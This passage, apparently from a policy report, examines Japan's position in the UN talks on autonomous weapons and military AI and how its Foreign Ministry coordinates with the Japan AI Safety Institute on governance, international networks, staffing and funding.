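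The answer is less clear if one operator supervises 200 such drones over a city and has a few seconds to judge each attack. It is doubtful that this supervision amounts to the "appropriate level of human judgment" that Japan requires. Japan set no threshold and accepted that the human involvement needed varies with the weapon and the situation. The proposed ban also covers weapons that both lack such judgment and can't be operated within a responsible chain of command. Almost any weapon that an officer orders into action could be said to have a chain of command, so a government that read the two conditions strictly could argue that the ban covers very little.

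### How the position developed

Much of this goes back to a paper that Japan submitted to the GGE in March 2019. In it, Japan said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, called for meaningful human involvement and defended the military value of partial autonomy.

Since 2022 Japan has worked on the details with its allies and partners. A January 2025 summary by Japan's disarmament delegation lists the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, South Korea and Poland among the countries that have submitted papers with it. The most important of these papers is a set of draft articles from March 2023, which the 2024 paper cites for its description of the weapons and for most of its specific restrictions. The phrase about appropriate human judgment closely resembles the wording of the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Japan's general principles were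 in place before the joint papers, but the United States had already accepted most of the detailed rules Japan now proposes.

The statements since then have been shorter and more cautious. Umetsu told the GGE in August 2024 that rules had to be universal to be effective. In November 2025 Japan's *Working paper* (2025) for the annual CCW meeting called for persistent work on "effective rules" under the convention. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. The paper reads like a speech, and Japan may have submitted it in writing because there was no chance to deliver it.

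On 7 September 2026, Ichikawa welcomed the report that the GGE had adopted three days earlier and said the talks should stay in the CCW, with its "major players". She wanted rules that could "command consensus".

Japan was blunter in May 2024, when it wrote that the talks needed "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". The three later statements don't repeat that phrase, but none of them endorses a binding treaty. Japan may be keeping its options open, or its diplomats may see no benefit in repeating an unpopular line.

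### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's September report contains agreed "elements" for states to build on, many of which match what Japan had asked for in 2024. As 日本時事新聞 reported, the elements include a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, duration and area, ways to stop a weapon where feasible, and the principle that responsibility can't pass to a machine. They exclude weapons for which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and the timing. The drone in the example above would still be covered, since it chooses its own targets.

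Governments disagreed about the next step. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a new protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Japan was not among them. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a non-binding document.

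| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | New protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Final decision | Instrument with its legal status left open | 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of the 21st. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that at about two in the morning on the final night, the GGE would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions under the draft text. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of who objected to what is hard to check because most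 of the meeting took place behind closed doors.

The decision is still an advance. The GGE's previous task was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group must now write the instrument itself and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too. The next session starts on 1 March 2027.

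Japan took part, but 日本時事新聞 could not confirm from published documents what its delegates said. The talks continue in the CCW, build on the GGE's report and still include the major powers, which is close to what Ichikawa had asked for in September. Russian and American resistance is enough to explain this outcome, so it doesn't show that Japan influenced it. If the GGE recommends a binding protocol in 2028, Japan would have to take it through the same procedure as the Council of Europe convention, very probably including a vote in the Diet.

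### The argument over a binding treaty

Most governments support a treaty. In October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. During the Review Conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

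The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users can't predict, and to restrict the rest. It argues that the GGE's elements mostly restate general humanitarian law and contain no agreement on what to prohibit. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at a January 2026 consultation asked for a ban on weapons that target people. Campaigners also warn against delay, because armies are already using the technology. They have a good precedent in the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in war.

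Japan replies that rules work only if the countries with the most advanced weapons help to write them. This matters to Japan because China, Russia and North Korea are its neighbours, and a treaty without them would restrict Japan's forces but not theirs. 日本時事新聞 found this reasoning sound in its analysis of the conference, but called on the government to explain before the March session whether it still holds the 2024 position.

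Japan evidently doesn't think that every weapons treaty needs the major powers. It belongs to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which other governments negotiated outside the CCW and which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. It also held the presidency of the mine-ban treaty's 2025 meeting. But Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban because of the threat from Russia, which shows the weakness that Japan worries about in treaties without the major powers.

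The reply is also stronger on where to negotiate than on whether the result should be binding. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could take part in the talks and still reject the rules. Non-binding rules make sense if the major powers would follow guidelines but refuse a treaty, but Japan has offered little evidence that they would.

### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

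In April 2025 Japan submitted another paper to the United Nations, this time on military uses of AI other than LAWS. These include intelligence analysis, command and control, logistics, training and cyber security. Software that picks out a tank in satellite images and shows it to an officer falls under this subject. A weapon that used the same software to find the tank and attack it without further human action would fall under the CCW talks.

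Japan wants to keep the two discussions separate because many military uses of AI are lawful, ordinary and have little to do with bans on weapons. In the newer paper, Japan (2025) listed better accuracy, faster analysis and labour savings among the benefits of military AI, and bias, misuse, escalation and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the risks. It also asked other nuclear powers to match a 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

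The preferred forums also differ. Japan supports the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, neither of which creates binding law. According to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026), the United Nations opened another forum in 2026.

This paper shows the Defense Ministry's influence more clearly. It cites the ministry's AI policy of July 2024, which names seven priority fields, starting with the detection and identification of targets, and treats human involvement as essential. To reduce risks such as bias and misuse, the ministry also draws on the AI Guidelines for Business, the civilian guidelines that MIC and METI wrote. The Basic Plan gives those two ministries no formal role in military AI talks, but some of their ideas have reached the talks through the Defense Ministry.

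## Working with Japan's AI Safety Institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) studies how to evaluate the safety of AI systems and helps develop standards. The government launched it on 14 February 2024 inside IPA, an agency that promotes information technology, according to METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). METI and the Digital Agency supervise IPA. Prime Minister Kishida had ordered the institute's creation two months earlier, after Britain and the United States set up their own.

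Most of the Japan AI Safety Institute's (J-AISI) output is practical. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists a guide to evaluating AI systems, a guide to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and a free testing tool released in September 2025. J-AISI and METI also run the study group that updates the AI Guidelines for Business.

J-AISI is not a regulator, but it plans to give technical help with the government's investigations of companies under the AI Act. The Act itself lets the government do no more than investigate, guide and advise companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

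The law may soon become stricter. On 18 November 2026 a working group at Japan's Cabinet Office proposed safety and reporting duties for companies whose AI could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism. Penalties would apply only to companies that disobey an order or fail to report. Nine days later, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that the government would change the law. J-AISI would be a natural technical adviser under the new rules, but that role would not give it the power to issue orders. The rules would also cover foreign companies, so a dispute over an order could easily become a matter for MOFA.

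### Who directs the institute

The Council of AISI, led by the Cabinet Office, decides government policy on AI safety. It brings together 12 ministries and agencies and five technical organisations. MOFA has belonged since the beginning, and the Cabinet Office's founding rules give it two seats, held by the heads of its Foreign Policy Bureau and Economic Affairs Bureau.

A steering committee deals with the institute's own plans and projects. J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, chairs it. She is a former IBM researcher and also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. Under its March 2025 rules, the committee meets about once a month and has 20 members from ministries and agencies. MOFA's two members are the director of the National Security Policy Division and the head of the International Digital Economy Office.

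A smaller secretaries' group meets about once a week. It consists of J-AISI staff and the committee members from the Cabinet Office, MIC, the education ministry and METI. MOFA can attend only if the group invites or adds it.

| Decision | Where officials discuss it | MOFA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy on AI safety | Council of AISI | Two bureau heads |
| J-AISI's plans and projects | Steering committee | Two officials at division level |
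| Week-to-week business | Secretaries' group | None unless invited |
| Policy on the international network | Cabinet Office, as lead under the Basic Plan | Supporting ministry |

MOFA can therefore object to a project or ask for one, but it probably sees many proposals only after four other ministries have discussed them.

### What the minutes show

The Council's first meeting, on 29 February 2024, lasted 35 minutes. MOFA sent one official from each of its two bureaus. Takaichi, then the science and technology minister, asked the ministries to lend J-AISI staff, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024).

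The head of MOFA's Economic Affairs Bureau and an official from the Foreign Policy Bureau joined the second meeting, held online in June 2024. J-AISI reported to the ministries on its overseas trips, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第２回）議事要旨* (2024). MOFA sent only one official, from the Economic Affairs Bureau, to the third meeting in March 2025. J-AISI again described the past year's international meetings, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025).

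None of the minutes attribute a comment to MOFA. They show that J-AISI told the ministry about its foreign contacts afterwards, but not whether MOFA had any say in them beforehand.

Since the AI Act, ministries have also discussed J-AISI at a working-level meeting under the AI Strategic Headquarters. Two MOFA officials attended on 22 January 2026, one from the Economic Diplomacy Strategy Division and one from the National Security Policy Division. The agenda in the Cabinet Office's *第2回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026) allotted 20 minutes to presentations on J-AISI and five to questions. In April, only Kadomoto, director of the Economic Diplomacy Strategy Division, represented MOFA. The minutes of that meeting summarise the discussion in a single line about questions.

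The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper for the April meeting, lists comments from earlier consultations. One person, whom the paper doesn't name, was concerned that there was no forum for considering Japan's external position on international cooperation. But the Council had existed for two years by then, with two MOFA bureau heads as members, and would have been an obvious place for that discussion.

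### The international network

Technical cooperation is different from representing Japan. Two institutes cooperate technically when they test the same model and compare results, which doesn't commit either government to anything. Representing Japan means stating the government's position or accepting a text on its behalf.

The international network of safety institutes does mostly technical work. The United States initiated it, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They met in Paris, Vancouver and San Diego in 2025 and in India in February 2026.

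In San Diego, the network's members agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "Safety" from their names earlier that year. Britain now coordinates the network, according to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

J-AISI attends for Japan and leads the work on joint testing. One joint exercise covered how to evaluate language models across languages, which matters to Japan because tests written in English can miss problems in Japanese. In India, the members published a document on where they agree about evaluation and which questions remain open.

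The Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report describes all five meetings without mentioning MOFA. The ministry may have helped prepare some of them, since the Basic Plan makes it a supporting body for the network, but no public evidence shows what it did.

The summits show the difference between the two jobs. A MIC parliamentary vice-minister represented Japan in person at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and one from MOFA did so in Paris in February 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. J-AISI also went to both cities. An earlier overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) shows that in Seoul it took part in a roundtable and exchanged views with foreign counterparts.

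J-AISI also works directly with individual institutes. It held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's institute on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. The Korean side presented its red teaming of multimodal AI, which handles images or sound as well as text (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). In May, J-AISI's chief researcher presented a system for responding to AI incidents, and the US standards institute NIST published the slides (Nimura, 2026, *AI-IRS*).

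The boundary is not perfectly clear, however, because one of J-AISI's three official roles is to help establish an "international consensus" on AI safety. Agreement on how to measure a dangerous capability could later influence the rules diplomats negotiate, even if the engineers who reached it had no authority to speak for Japan.

### MOFA's contacts with J-AISI

The best-documented contact between MOFA and J-AISI is a lunch Kadomoto hosted on 19 March 2026, during the week when MOFA hosted AI policy officials from seven countries. The officials exchanged views at the lunch with J-AISI and three research institutes, according to MOFA's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). They also went to the Friends Group meeting, startups, a drone manufacturer, METI and the University of Tokyo that week.

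The lunch made sensible use of both organisations, since MOFA could bring the officials to Tokyo and J-AISI could explain how to test AI systems. But it was one lunch in a week devoted largely to Japanese companies, and MOFA has announced no resulting project with J-AISI.

J-AISI also teaches on courses run by the aid agency JICA. One of these, organised with a cybersecurity training centre for Southeast Asia, fits MOFA's interest in helping developing countries. The courses connect J-AISI to MOFA indirectly, because the ministry is responsible for aid policy.

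A J-AISI role is harder to find in agreements that MOFA negotiated. The institute's best-known agreement is with a company, Anthropic. They signed a memorandum in October 2025 on sharing evaluation methods and developing tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi the same day, and Murakami and the AI minister, Onoda, also attended. The Cabinet Office's list of attendees doesn't include a MOFA official.

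The Cabinet Office also mentions a memorandum between the United States and Japan that promotes industry standards. It does not explain who negotiated the memorandum or what it requires of J-AISI.

### Security risks of frontier models

Cyberattacks have made closer cooperation more urgent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's coding tool to automate most of an attack. The Cabinet Office cited the case in its April paper and said humans did 10–20 percent of the work.

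Three Japanese bodies have different parts in the response:

- J-AISI evaluates AI systems and plans to collect information on AI incidents, including from foreign institutes.
- The National Cybersecurity Office, in the Cabinet Secretariat, coordinates cyber defence across the government.
- MOFA's Cyber Security Policy Division works with allies and other partners, contributes to international rules and helps developing countries improve their defences.

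MOFA created that division in 2016, later merged it into the National Security Policy Division, and re-established it on 1 September 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Foreign Ministry Sets Up Cyber Security Policy Division* (2026) reports that the new division has about 10 to 20 staff, all of whom also work for the National Security Policy Division. So the change makes it clearer who handles cyber diplomacy but doesn't necessarily add people. The new division should at least be able to keep in touch with J-AISI easily, because the National Security Policy Division has a seat on the steering committee.

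The April paper proposed that J-AISI share incident information with the National Cybersecurity Office, the National Security Secretariat, the Defense Ministry, METI and other bodies, but it did not name MOFA. If South Korea's institute warned J-AISI that a new American model could break into power-grid controls, J-AISI would tell the National Cybersecurity Office, which could help warn electricity companies. But if Japan wanted the US government to press the developer to restrict the model, MOFA would probably have to make the request, and it might hear about the problem second-hand. The paper doesn't explain how MOFA would get the information.

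J-AISI also had little to tell MOFA about some of these risks. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in April that the institute was not checking models for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to manipulate users' beliefs or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). In June, Japan's finance minister cited an assessment by Britain's institute when explaining why access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mattered, according to a transcript on Mondo Visione.

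### More money, but the same legal status

The government is trying to expand J-AISI's staff. In December 2025 Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. J-AISI had about 30 in March 2026, including part-time staff, and it is unclear how many have joined since.

The institute's funding has grown faster than its staff. It received 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, and the government set aside 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office planned to transfer the new money to METI, which would pass it to IPA. Supplementary budgets are a poor basis for hiring permanent experts, so the Cabinet Office is also looking for stable funding.

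The Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend about 13 officials for one or two years. Three would work on security and one would handle relations with foreign institutes. A diplomat would suit the foreign relations post and keep MOFA regularly informed about J-AISI's foreign work, but the plan does not reserve the post for any ministry.

The institute's legal status has not visibly changed. The governing party wants the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor, which would require a change in the law, but J-AISI's overview of July 2026 still lists only METI and the Digital Agency as supervisors. The institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" and admits that it struggles to respond quickly because its many participating bodies have different rules for handling information. Civil service pay also makes recruitment harder.

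### Britain and the United States

J-AISI's annual report compares these arrangements with those abroad. Britain put its institute inside a ministry, so one organisation handles both policy and technical work. In the United States, the State Department, the Commerce Department and NIST share the job. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and other ministries set policy and J-AISI does the technical work.

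| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Parent body | IPA | Science, innovation and technology ministry | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Staff | About 30 | About 200 | About 60 |
| Work on frontier models | Preparing to evaluate them | Privileged access to leading models | Pre-release testing agreements with developers |

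The staff figures come from J-AISI's March 2026 report. The Cabinet Office's April paper puts the American centre's staff at only about 30, but that figure dates from 2024 and makes the Japanese and American institutes look closer in size than they were.

The British and Japanese institutes differ in role as well as size, and both differences matter to MOFA. Britain's institute also helps to keep the country in touch with both the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026). Murakami can discuss test results with her British counterpart as a fellow expert, but if the conversation turns to government policy, she has to bring in the Cabinet Office and possibly MOFA.
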